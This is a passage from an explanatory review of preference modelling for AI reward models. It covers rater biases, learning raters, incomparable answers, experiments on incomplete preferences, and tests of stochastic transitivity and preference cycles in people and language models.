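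Setting a lower β for a whole question does not correct a bias. If the developer uses β = 0.5 because raters seem unreliable about length, the 65% share implies a gap of 1.24 instead of 0.62, since noisier choices require a stronger preference to produce the same share. To weaken the bias, the developer has to give a lower β to choices of the longer answer than to choices of the shorter one. In the example, the fitted gap is zero only if the first β is 35/65, or 54%, of the second. If it is any lower, the fit favours the shorter answer.

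The 2026 method by Horter and colleagues does treat the two choices differently, because a language model sets β according to how biased the chosen answer looks. Someone who avoids a well-known error therefore keeps a high β, even on a question that most people get wrong.

Horter and colleagues tested it on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each pair of answers contained the least biased one available, which they treated as correct, and the most biased one. They labelled the pairs using simulated raters rather than people, and these raters chose the biased answer in a set proportion of cases. They then trained a reward model and a language model on the results. The table shows how often the language model gave the correct answer after this training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

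| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β of 1 | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the language model learned the majority's mistake almost perfectly. The improvement from varying β depended on the judge's accuracy. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, but by no more than one point for the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy. The experiment compared varying β only with fixed and random values, so it does not show whether the method works better than training directly on the judge's verdicts.

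The method assumes that the judge does not share the raters' bias, which is doubtful for matters of style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four language models pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, and told them to judge only the formatting. One answer in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges could declare a tie, but did so in only 2–7% of comparisons. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases.

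In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them in one of these styles. The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when comparing answers and about 9% when scoring them separately. Some rewrites may have been real improvements, but the judges saw the same rewrites under both procedures, so this cannot explain the whole difference. Separate scores may also miss small differences in quality that a comparison would reveal. A developer who uses a language model to detect bias towards length or confidence would benefit from checking the model against answers known to be equally good.

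Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method discounts what people say in favour of a language model's estimate of what they meant. Their questions mostly concern errors that psychologists have studied for decades, such as judging that someone is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. But a reader who prefers a long, warm answer about her father may not be making an error.

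### People who are still learning

Some systematic errors fade with experience. The woman might at first prefer warm answers like B, then discover after a few weeks that factual ones like A help her more. A developer who pools all her choices would learn an average of her early mistakes and her later judgment.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied mathematically what an observer can infer in this situation. The person sees how much reward each of her choices brings, but the observer sees only the choices. In one version, the only assumption is that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by always predicting that her most recent choice is the best one. But no method can reliably recover the rewards of the other options. Someone who has settled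 on A gives no further evidence about how much worse B is, or whether B is better than C.

In the other version, she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge on the true values. She keeps choosing every option occasionally, so an observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards, which fixes the zero point, can recover all the rewards from how often she picks each option. Whether an observer can also closely match her eventual choice probabilities, by a stricter measure of error, remains a conjecture.

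Both versions require that her true preferences stay the same and that she eventually learns them. A rater who never finds out that a confident medical answer was wrong doesn't meet the second requirement, and her bias will last throughout data collection.

### Errors caused by limited time

Resource rationality explains errors as the result of using limited time and computing power well. On this view, a person minimises the effort of thinking while trying to get a good result, or chooses the best of the few calculations she can carry out. The derivation of the Boltzmann formula from the effort of deliberation is a simple case, in which saving effort makes choices more random. Other shortcuts lead to errors in a particular direction. If longer answers are usually more complete, a rater with thirty seconds may sensibly use length as a clue, but she will then overrate the padded copy of A.

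This gives a developer a way to investigate why raters chose the padded answer 65% of the time. If raters with ten minutes for each comparison choose it only 52% of the time, most of the original preference for length looks like a shortcut. If the share stays at 65%, they may like longer answers, or they may have a bias that extra time does not remove. The test assumes that people's slower choices are closer to what they really prefer. This is plausible for checking facts but less so for judging tone, where a first impression may be what matters.

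Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory explain many biases and indicate which planners are likely. They object that it seems extremely difficult to carry out, and that it assumes human goals are roughly what evolution selected for. The objection about goals applies to theories on which evolution shaped people's mental shortcuts. It has less force if people learn shortcuts from experience while pursuing their own goals. The objection about difficulty is harder to answer, because almost any error can be explained as a good use of time, given the right assumptions about how much effort thinking takes and what the person has experienced. Without independent evidence about both, a developer could explain the same choices by assuming a different level of effort and a different reward.

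### Training people to fit the model

A developer can try to make people's choices fit the model instead of revising the model. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the interface might nudge raters to judge by regret, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took up the idea of influencing people to conform to a chosen preference model. If raters judge clips by the rule the algorithm assumes, the algorithm can recover their rewards even if nobody would naturally use that rule. Chan and colleagues raised the possibility of training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, because a robot that accounted for the bias could learn more from them.

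For this to work, training must change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. An experimenter can easily check this with clips from a simple game by telling participants what earns points and seeing whether their choices reveal it. A developer collecting ratings of answers about dementia has no known reward to check against. If the developer tells raters to ignore length and the share choosing the padded answer falls from 65% to 50%, the instruction may have removed a bias. It may also have stopped people from reporting that they found the longer answer easier to read.

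## When outputs cannot be ranked against each other

Calling a choice biased assumes that the person has a real preference that her choice fails to match. But for some pairs of answers, she may have no preference. Suppose the woman who asked about her father's driving reads answers A and B carefully. A is franker and B is kinder. She doesn't find either answer better, but she wouldn't call them equally good either. She would call two copies of A equally good if they differed only by a comma.

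Two outputs are incomparable for a person when she finds neither one better but doesn't find them equally good. Her preferences are then incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such a pair a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country while at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

### The small-improvement argument

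*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) sets out the standard test for distinguishing tied answers from answers that cannot be ranked against each other, which is to improve one of them slightly. Let A+ be answer A with a sympathetic first line and a plainer statement of one of the risks.

1. The woman prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
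4. If A and B were equally good, then A+, being better than A, would also be better than B, and she would prefer it.
5. She does not prefer it, so A and B are not equally good.

Step 4 relies on transitivity, which can fail, as it does for the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. If A has one lump, B has two and A+ has three, she passes the test even though she cares only about sweetness. Benavoli and colleagues call this a limit of discernibility, meaning that the person has a single utility but notices only differences above some threshold.

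Improving A further can separate the two cases. If A is at most one threshold below B, two improvements that each exceed the threshold will put A more than one threshold above B, and she will then prefer A. If she still has no preference after several improvements that she clearly notices, poor discrimination is not the explanation.

### Ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability

Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. Some think it is ignorance, meaning that one answer is better or the two are exactly equal, but the person comparing them does not know which. Wang calls this a minority position and disagrees with it, but does not try to refute it. Wang does argue that the gap is not just ignorance of the consequences, using the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard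 even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. Someone who favours the ignorance view can accept this and say that the student does not know how much each consequence matters.

John Broome treats these cases as vagueness. There may be no fact about whether A is better than B, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang holds that A and B can be compared, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. As Wang describes her view, the two answers are in the same neighbourhood of value, but there is no exact way to weigh kindness against frankness, and it is always wrong in some way to choose between them by tossing a coin. Wang disagrees about the coin, at least for minor choices such as whether to holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has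 Gaudí's buildings. Finally, A and B may be truly incomparable, so that neither is better and they are neither equal nor on a par.

For a developer, what matters most is whether the woman is merely ignorant. If she is, each answer has a correct score, and better information might reveal it. On the other readings, there is no single correct gap in reward between A and B, however much data the developer collects.

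### The reply that people choose in the end

An economist might answer that this makes no practical difference, because the woman has to click on something, the assistant has to give some answer, and her click can count as her preference. That seems right for a single low-stakes decision. If she would accept either answer, she has no reason to complain when the assistant gives her A.

Problems arise when a developer uses an annotator's click to predict other choices. Benavoli and colleagues point to research on two-stage choice, in which people first discard the clearly worse options and then pick among the rest by some secondary criterion, often with a random element. If annotators who cannot rank two answers click on the shorter one to finish the task, the reward model will learn to favour short answers, even for prompts where people have real preferences and length should not matter.

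Her choices may also depend on what she has already refused. Under Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, she may swap B for A at the start. But if she has just refused A+ to keep B, she will not then accept A, which is worse than A+. Both choices are sensible, and no fixed scores for A and B reproduce them.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Experimenters cannot observe a gap in someone's preferences directly, so they look for behaviour that complete preferences would rule out. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) studied choices involving gambles with unknown odds. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that cannot satisfy both completeness and certainty independence. Certainty independence means that a person's preference between two gambles stays the same when each is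 mixed with the same sure payment in the same proportion.

Either assumption could be false. Someone with complete preferences might, for instance, like to randomise as a hedge against unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl therefore designed a second task for which the two explanations predict different choices. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In this model, called variational Bewley preferences, a person has several probability estimates and prefers one gamble to another only if it does better on all of them, with some allowance for the less plausible ones. According to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, choice mistakes, distorted probabilities and the coffee drinker's kind of indifference do not explain the result, which held when the experimenters changed the prize.

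Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this work, along with Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2023), as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. Cettolin and Riedl's evidence is fairly strong for gambles. But their participants lacked a preference because they did not know the odds, whereas the woman has read both answers and is torn between two things she values. The figure of one half is therefore weak evidence of how often annotators have gaps in their preferences.

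*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 experiment on conflicts between criteria, in which Amos Tversky and colleagues compared two ways of eliciting a preference. When 104 people chose directly, 48% picked a particular option. Another 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing value to make the two options equally good, and only 12% of them favoured the same option. Many people may have had no clear preference until the procedure created one, or they may have had a preference that one of the procedures distorted.

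Charging people to defer a choice can help distinguish options they cannot rank from options they value equally. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants made 75 decisions about lotteries and could defer any of them. The experimenters drew one decision at random for payment and charged the participant €0.50 or £0.50 if she had deferred it. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, so someone who risks the fee probably does not regard the options as equal, although she may just want more time to think.

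*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants could choose several items from a menu. They later picked one to keep, and received less cash if that item was not among their earlier choices. Someone with a favourite has a reason to select only that item, while someone who is indifferent loses nothing by selecting every item they like equally. Annotators for chat assistants could work under similar rules, with separate responses for "either would do" and "I can't rank these".

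### What forced choice does to the data

If annotators must choose between outputs A and B and they split evenly, the split can have very different causes. Each would need a different follow-up question.

| Situation | What lies behind the split | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Each annotator finds A and B equally good | They prefer A+ to B |
| Incomparability | Each annotator has a gap between A and B | They still have no preference between A+ and B |
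| Uncertainty | They want the more accurate answer but cannot tell which it is | They agree once they have checked the facts |
| Divided population | Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | Each person gives the same answer when asked again |

The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal rewards in every case, because ln(0.5/0.5) is zero. A button for ties would not fully solve the problem, since annotators could press it in any of the first three situations. The human annotators for Skywork AI's reward models discarded a pair when they could not tell which answer was better. This keeps a false tie out of the data, but the reward model will still score both answers.

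The following example shows another problem. Suppose the woman rates answers from 0 to 10 on kindness and frankness. The last two columns give each answer's overall score when kindness counts for 40% and for 60%.

| Answer | Kindness | Frankness | Score at 40% | Score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| A+ | 3.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

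Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person who must choose between incomparable options combines her utilities using a weight that varies between occasions. If the weight on kindness follows a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the woman picks A over B half the time. She picks A+ over A every time, because it is better on both qualities, but she picks A+ over B only 66% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that gives A and B equal rewards must predict that A+ beats both equally often. If a developer never collects comparisons of A+ with B, the fitted model will predict that A+ almost always beats B.

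Benavoli and colleagues' formula is the Gaussian random utility model with noise that varies from pair to pair. The noise is large when the two utilities rank the options in opposite orders and zero when the options differ by the same amount on both. Choice frequencies alone therefore cannot establish incomparability, because a person with one utility and correlated errors could produce the same percentages, and so could a population whose members each give the two utilities a fixed weighting. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would have to ask the same people again or let them decline to choose.

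### Representing preferences that have gaps

Several formal tools can record a gap in a ranking. The table shows four of them applied to the same answers, with an ordinary single score for comparison.

| Representation | A or B | A+ or A | A+ or B | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, kindness counts for 50% | Tie | A+ | A+ | A |
| Two scores, one for each quality | Unranked | A+ | Unranked | Unranked |
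| Every weight from 40% to 60% | Unranked | A+ | Unranked | A |
| Interval of overall scores | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | A |
| Choice function, best on some quality | Keeps both | A+ | Keeps both | Keeps both |

A partial order is the most direct option. It lists the pairs that the woman ranks, such as A+ over A and B over C, and leaves out the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a bare list of comparisons takes up a lot of space and gives almost no guidance about new options. Conditional preference networks, one of the alternatives they recommend, shorten the list with rules about single features, such as "if the question is about safety, a franker answer is better, other things being equal". Such a rule does not settle a choice between answers that differ in several ways.

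A vector-valued utility keeps a separate score for each quality and ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. This avoids setting an exchange rate between qualities, but it leaves too many pairs unranked. A and C, for example, are unranked because C is kinder, even though the woman would pick A about 98% of the time under the varying weights above. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point that when several rankings are based on numerical scores, combining them by keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree discards a lot of information.

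Using a range of weights recovers the preference for A over C, since A beats C at every weight from 40% to 60%. But someone has to choose the range. With these limits, A would need to gain more than 1.2 points on both qualities to beat B at every weight, and the woman's attitudes don't seem to determine such a precise figure.

An interval-valued utility records only the lowest and highest score for each answer. Under a strict rule, one answer is better than another only if its whole interval is higher. A's scores run from 5.4 to 6.6 and A+'s from 5.9 to 7.1, so the intervals overlap and the rule doesn't rank A+ above A, even though A+ is obviously preferable. The intervals don't record that the two scores rise and fall together.

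Choice functions describe which options a person does not reject. Given A, B and C, the woman might reject C and keep both A and B. Benavoli and colleagues consider one rule that keeps every option that no other option beats on all utilities, and another that keeps only options that are best on at least one utility. The first rule would keep a compromise answer scoring 5 on both qualities, but the second would reject it. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, Benavoli and colleagues recovered the shape of both from 100 choices among 60 options. Their method assumed that there were two utilities, but a developer with real annotators would not know the number.

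All these methods give up having a single quantity to maximise. A developer can train a model to be kinder and franker as long as both can improve together, but beyond that point she must choose a weight or leave the choice open. Choosing a weight restores a complete ranking, which training then exaggerates. If λ = 0.25 and the reference model gives A and B equally often, a weight of 40% on kindness produces a model that gives A 99% of the time, while a weight of 60% produces one that gives B 99% of the time.

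Benavoli and colleagues argue that leaving the choice open benefits human oversight. They analyse a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person. If the person has to choose between incomparable options, the robot will treat her reversals as errors, and a robot that is certain about her utilities will never find deferring optimal. This result depends heavily on the robot's certainty, because a robot with a single uncertain score for each option may also have reason to defer. If the person is rational and can report incomparability, the analysis guarantees only that no alternative is better than deferring on every utility.

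These tools also assume that strict preferences are transitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which incompleteness and intransitivity appeared together. Theorists have shown that preferences with both features are coherent in principle. But according to the paper, nobody has yet put such preferences into the standard framework for choice under risk and uncertainty or tested them against data.

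### Can an optimising agent identify a hard choice?

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incomparability because their designers built them to optimise. Engineers usually handle several objectives in one of two ways. They can combine the objectives into one number, as a self-driving car's planner does when it adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. Such a planner always scores one option higher than the other or scores them equally. Or engineers can list the options that no other option beats on every objective. Researchers did this for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies, set out the trade-offs between deaths and regional fairness, and left the decision to policymakers.

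The list does not identify hard choices either. It can contain two equally good options, or one that is plainly better overall than another, as preventing an atrocity is better than eating a piece of cake. Wang adds that an agent's hesitation does not reliably indicate a hard choice, since evenly spread probabilities may reflect a tie or missing information.

The argument is sound for an agent with one fixed reward, but Wang's remedy shows that it does not apply to optimisation in general. Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. Two such models with weights of 40% and 60% would disagree about A and B, and would still disagree after A is slightly improved to A+, even though each is an ordinary optimiser. It remains difficult to know why the models disagree. Reward models trained on different samples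 of data may disagree because the data are thin, so the method works only if the weights represent trade-offs that the person regards as permissible.

Wang treats language models as a special case. A chat assistant can say a choice is hard, but Wang thinks it does so by predicting what a decision-maker would say, and no study has shown that these models can tell incomparability from a tie or from uncertainty. This may matter less for the woman than Wang suggests. A fourth answer that asks whether she wants the medical facts first or help with the conversation could earn a higher reward than A or B. An assistant trained on a single score could therefore learn to respond well to a hard choice without identifying it as one.

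Wang also doubts that annotators could supply the missing labels, because distinguishing incomparability from indifference takes careful conceptual work. The small-improvement test partly avoids this problem. Annotators need only say whether they have a preference between A and B, between A+ and A, and between A+ and B, and the developer can infer from their answers whether A and B are incomparable. The test requires three comparisons instead of one, and it relies on annotators to report honestly when they have no preference.

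Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning systems with norms for their social roles rather than with preferences. Wang objects in a single sentence that those norms can also produce incomparable options. This is correct if the norms have to pick out the best answer. For example, A and B remain incomparable under a norm that an assistant should be both frank and kind. But a norm can also set a minimum. If the role requires an assistant to mention what a family must report, A passes, C fails, and B passes if it includes that fact. The assistant may then give any answer that passes, without ranking them. The objection applies again when two requirements conflict and no answer can meet both.

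## Testing whether choices fit a single ordering

If every answer has a single score, people's choices should follow certain patterns. The patterns concern how often people pick each answer, because choices vary from one occasion to the next. A developer can check for these patterns if people have compared at least three answers to the same prompt in pairs.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

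Write p(A,B) for the probability of picking A over B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 50%. Three conditions set a minimum for p(A,C):

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** p(A,C) is at least 50%.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** p(A,C) is at least the larger of the two.

The table shows what each condition rules out when people pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

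| A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fits |
| 72% | Holds | Holds | Holds | Does not fit |
| 65% | Holds | Holds | Fails | Does not fit |
| 55% | Holds | Fails | Fails | Does not fit |
| 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Does not fit |

The majority choices form a cycle only in the last row, and no utility function can represent a cycle. In the other four rows, most choices favour A over B, B over C and A over C, so the majority choices still give one ranking.

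A strong violation does refute all random utility models in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, whether that distribution is Gumbel, Gaussian or any other shape. In these models, the chance of picking the better answer never falls as the gap between the scores grows. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so these models predict that people will pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B or B over C.

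### How one ranking can break the conditions

A person with a single ranking can violate strong transitivity if some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose a reader chooses answer A over a copy with one spelling mistake 99% of the time, the copy over B 55% of the time, and A over B 57% of the time. Strong transitivity would require her to choose A over B at least 99% of the time. Her choices still fit a single ranking, with A first, the copy second and B third. The two versions of A differ in only one respect, so she rarely gets that comparison wrong.

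Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, found a similar pattern in data on the shapes of US legislative districts. Respondents said which of two districts was more compact. In one set of three, they picked the first district over the second 100% of the time, the second over the third 67% of the time, and the first over the third only 70% of the time. This breaks the strong condition but not the other two. Among 48 sets of three districts, 17 broke the strong condition, three broke the moderate one and none broke the weak one. These are raw counts from about 55 comparisons per pair, so sampling error may account for some of the 17.

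Bower and Balzano propose that people have one fixed weight for each feature but compare two options using only the features on which the options differ most. They assume that the true ranking is the one a person would give using every feature. On six of seven test sets, their model predicted people's full rankings better than a Bradley–Terry model with the same features.

Selective attention of this kind can also produce a cycle. Suppose the woman who asked about her father's driving cares equally about three qualities:

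| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 8 | 15 |

By total score, she ranks A first and C last. If she instead judges each pair by the quality on which the two answers differ most, she picks A over B for accuracy, B over C for warmth and C over A for brevity. These choices violate weak transitivity. Her choices alone cannot settle whether she really prefers A to C, because that depends on whether one trusts the totals or the choices.

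### Separating misfit from sampling error

Observed percentages differ from the underlying probabilities by chance, so a developer needs to know how much misfit chance alone would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for comparisons that yield an amount, such as the winning margin in a basketball game. Their basic test has three steps:

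1. Find the scores whose differences come closest to the average margins.
2. For each pair, square the difference between the average margin and the fitted one, and multiply it by the number of comparisons. Add up the results.
3. Simulate how large this total would be if only noise separated the margins from the scores.

Suppose A beats B by 2 points on average, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by only 1. The best-fitting scores give margins of 1, 1 and 2, so each is off by one point. The squared errors, summed over all comparisons, total 30 with 10 comparisons per pair and 60 with 20. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 3, noise alone would produce a total of at least 30 about 7% of the time and at least 60 about 1% of the time. Twenty comparisons per pair are therefore enough to reject the single set of scores at the usual 5% level.

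A still beats C, so the rejection would not show a cycle. Singh and Davidov split the margins into a part that scores can produce and a cyclic part, and note that choices become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates.

The standard alternative, which Kendall and Smith proposed in 1940, counts cycles. In a simulation with 30 items and cyclic margins among four of them, it detected the cyclic margins in 8% of trials, compared with 82% for the new test. Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine NBA seasons and, in every one, rejected the hypothesis that a single set of team strengths fit the results. But the teams in cycles changed considerably from season to season. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. Trades and injuries may explain some of the misfit, because the test assumes that a team's strength stays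 constant all season.

The method is currently of limited use for preference data. Datasets with two answers per prompt contain no closed loop of comparisons, so the test cannot detect anything in them. If each pair is compared only once, the test also cannot distinguish noise from misfit without further information, such as which items are suspect. Singh and Davidov sketch a version for the Bradley–Terry model, where each comparison yields only a winner, but they consider a fully satisfactory test for such data an open problem.

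The null hypothesis in these tests is that scores exist, so a failure to reject it may only mean that there are too few data. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so rejecting it is positive evidence for a ranking.

For each set of three answers, the test measures how far the observed choices are from the nearest pattern that breaks weak transitivity. Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time, and do the same for B over C and A over C. The nearest such pattern keeps the first two figures and lowers the third to 50%. The test can reject that pattern at the 5% level with about 26 comparisons per pair. If all three figures are 60%, it needs about 106. With more than three answers, the result depends on whichever three come closest to breaking weak transitivity.

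Toyoda proves that the test's error rate stays close to the chosen level, however many items there are, once each pair has enough comparisons. Simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair are consistent with this. No one has yet applied the test to real data, and it requires the same number of independent comparisons for every pair, which preference datasets rarely provide.

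### Experiments on individuals

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In one experiment, participants chose 20 times between each pair of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance as a shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

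Several participants in Tversky's experiment tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles had similar odds, but the better odds when the difference was large, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky proposed that people ignore small differences in probability until they add up to a noticeable one.

The experiment does not show how common such cycles are. Tversky selected the eight participants from a group of 18 after a preliminary session because their choices already tended towards this pattern. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of weak transitivity for only one of the eight.

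In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober question whether weak transitivity is the right thing to test, because a person can violate it without ever having cyclic preferences. Suppose the woman's priorities change from day to day. On a third of days she ranks the answers A, B, C, on another third B, C, A, and on the rest C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but over many days she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

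A person who switches between rankings can produce cycles, but only weak ones. Any one ranking can be consistent with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so their probabilities add up to at most 200%. She could therefore produce a cycle in which each answer beats the next 60% of the time, which adds up to 180%, but not one in which each does so 70% of the time, which adds up to 210%.

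Regenwetter and colleagues used limits of this kind to reassess Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that the data from many of these studies are consistent with transitive preferences. This considerably weakens the case that individuals often have cyclic preferences. But the test is lenient, since someone with cyclic preferences and noisy choices could also stay within the limits. Passing it also does not support the preferentist assumption of one underlying ranking, because a person whose ranking changes from day to day has transitive preferences each day but no single ranking for a reward model to recover.

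### Do people who rate model answers form cycles?

Chat answers differ from gambles, so a developer would want to know how often one person's judgments of model answers form a cycle. Published measurements seem scarce. Liu and colleagues say human preferences are often intransitive but do not report how often cycles occur. A proper measurement would need each person to compare all three pairs from a set of three answers to the same prompt, preferably several times.

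Large datasets do not necessarily help test whether choices fit a single ordering. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. At least 95% come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was written later but has a higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these preferences can never form a cycle, whatever individual voters think. The smaller sources include Chatbot Arena, where a person usually sees only two answers to a prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

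Jahan and colleagues measured cycles only among AI judges. They asked three language models to pick the better of two answers, and took the majority of three responses for each pair. In sets of three answers where the first two judgments formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, they checked whether the third judgment completed a cycle. The table also shows how much each judge's agreement with human choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

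| AI judge | Cycles | Change in agreement after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | −2.0 points |

A judge that tossed a coin would form cycles 50% of the time by this measure, because the third judgment would contradict the chain as often as it completed it. The three models formed cycles much less often. Either noise or a consistent preference for one position could produce cycles. For example, a judge that sees the pairs in the order A–B, B–C and C–A and always picks the first answer will form a cycle every time. The two judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to order, although three models are too few to establish a connection. The three models are also older, so their rates may not apply to current judges.

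These rates say nothing about how often people form cycles. They matter mainly for training data that language models have labelled.

### Repeated choices by seven language models

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a more thorough test on seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The test used four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two were matters of judgment (which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice). The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars.

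Each model compared every pair of items many times. Chawla and colleagues varied the prompt's wording, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters, so that a bias toward a position or letter would not be mistaken for a preference between the items.

Their test measures how far the choices fall short of strong transitivity. They ordered the items by average win rate, then fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the gap between two items' win rates, requiring only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with as many comparisons as the real one. If the real choices fall short by more than nearly all the simulated ones, a single ordering with independent noise is an unlikely explanation.

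They rejected that explanation for nearly every model and task. The result held when they used only choices made with the same prompt wording and order of presentation. But the size of the misfit varied greatly. In these narrower tests, the average shortfall exceeded what noise would produce by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. With enough comparisons, a test can detect a misfit too small to matter in practice.

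Some of the violations are real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The test statistic combines such cycles with milder violations, so it does not show how often cycles occur. Chawla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, because their test only rules out a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. A single ordering could still explain the choices if the noise depends on the pair, as in the example with the spelling mistake.

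### A mixture of several orderings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model's choices come from several consistent orderings. In their mixture model, the chance of picking A over B is

P(A over B) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))],

where σ is the logistic function and the sum covers the orderings k. Each time the model makes a choice, it uses ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model with the scores rₖ for that ordering.

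Suppose there are no coin tosses and three equally likely orderings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In each, the top answer scores 2, the middle one 1 and the last one 0. The chance of picking A over B is the average of 73.1%, 11.9% and 73.1%, or 52.7%. The chances of picking B over C and C over A are the same, so the choices form a weak cycle although every ordering is consistent. With scores of 10, 5 and 0, each chance rises to 66.2%. The chance can approach two thirds but never exceed it, for the reason given in the discussion of changing rankings, so the mixture cannot reproduce a 70% cycle.

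Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings and calculated the effective number of orderings from the weight of each. Two equally common orderings give an effective number of 2, and an ordering that accounts for few choices adds little. An asterisk marks fits that did not meet their standards for numerical reliability.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
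| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

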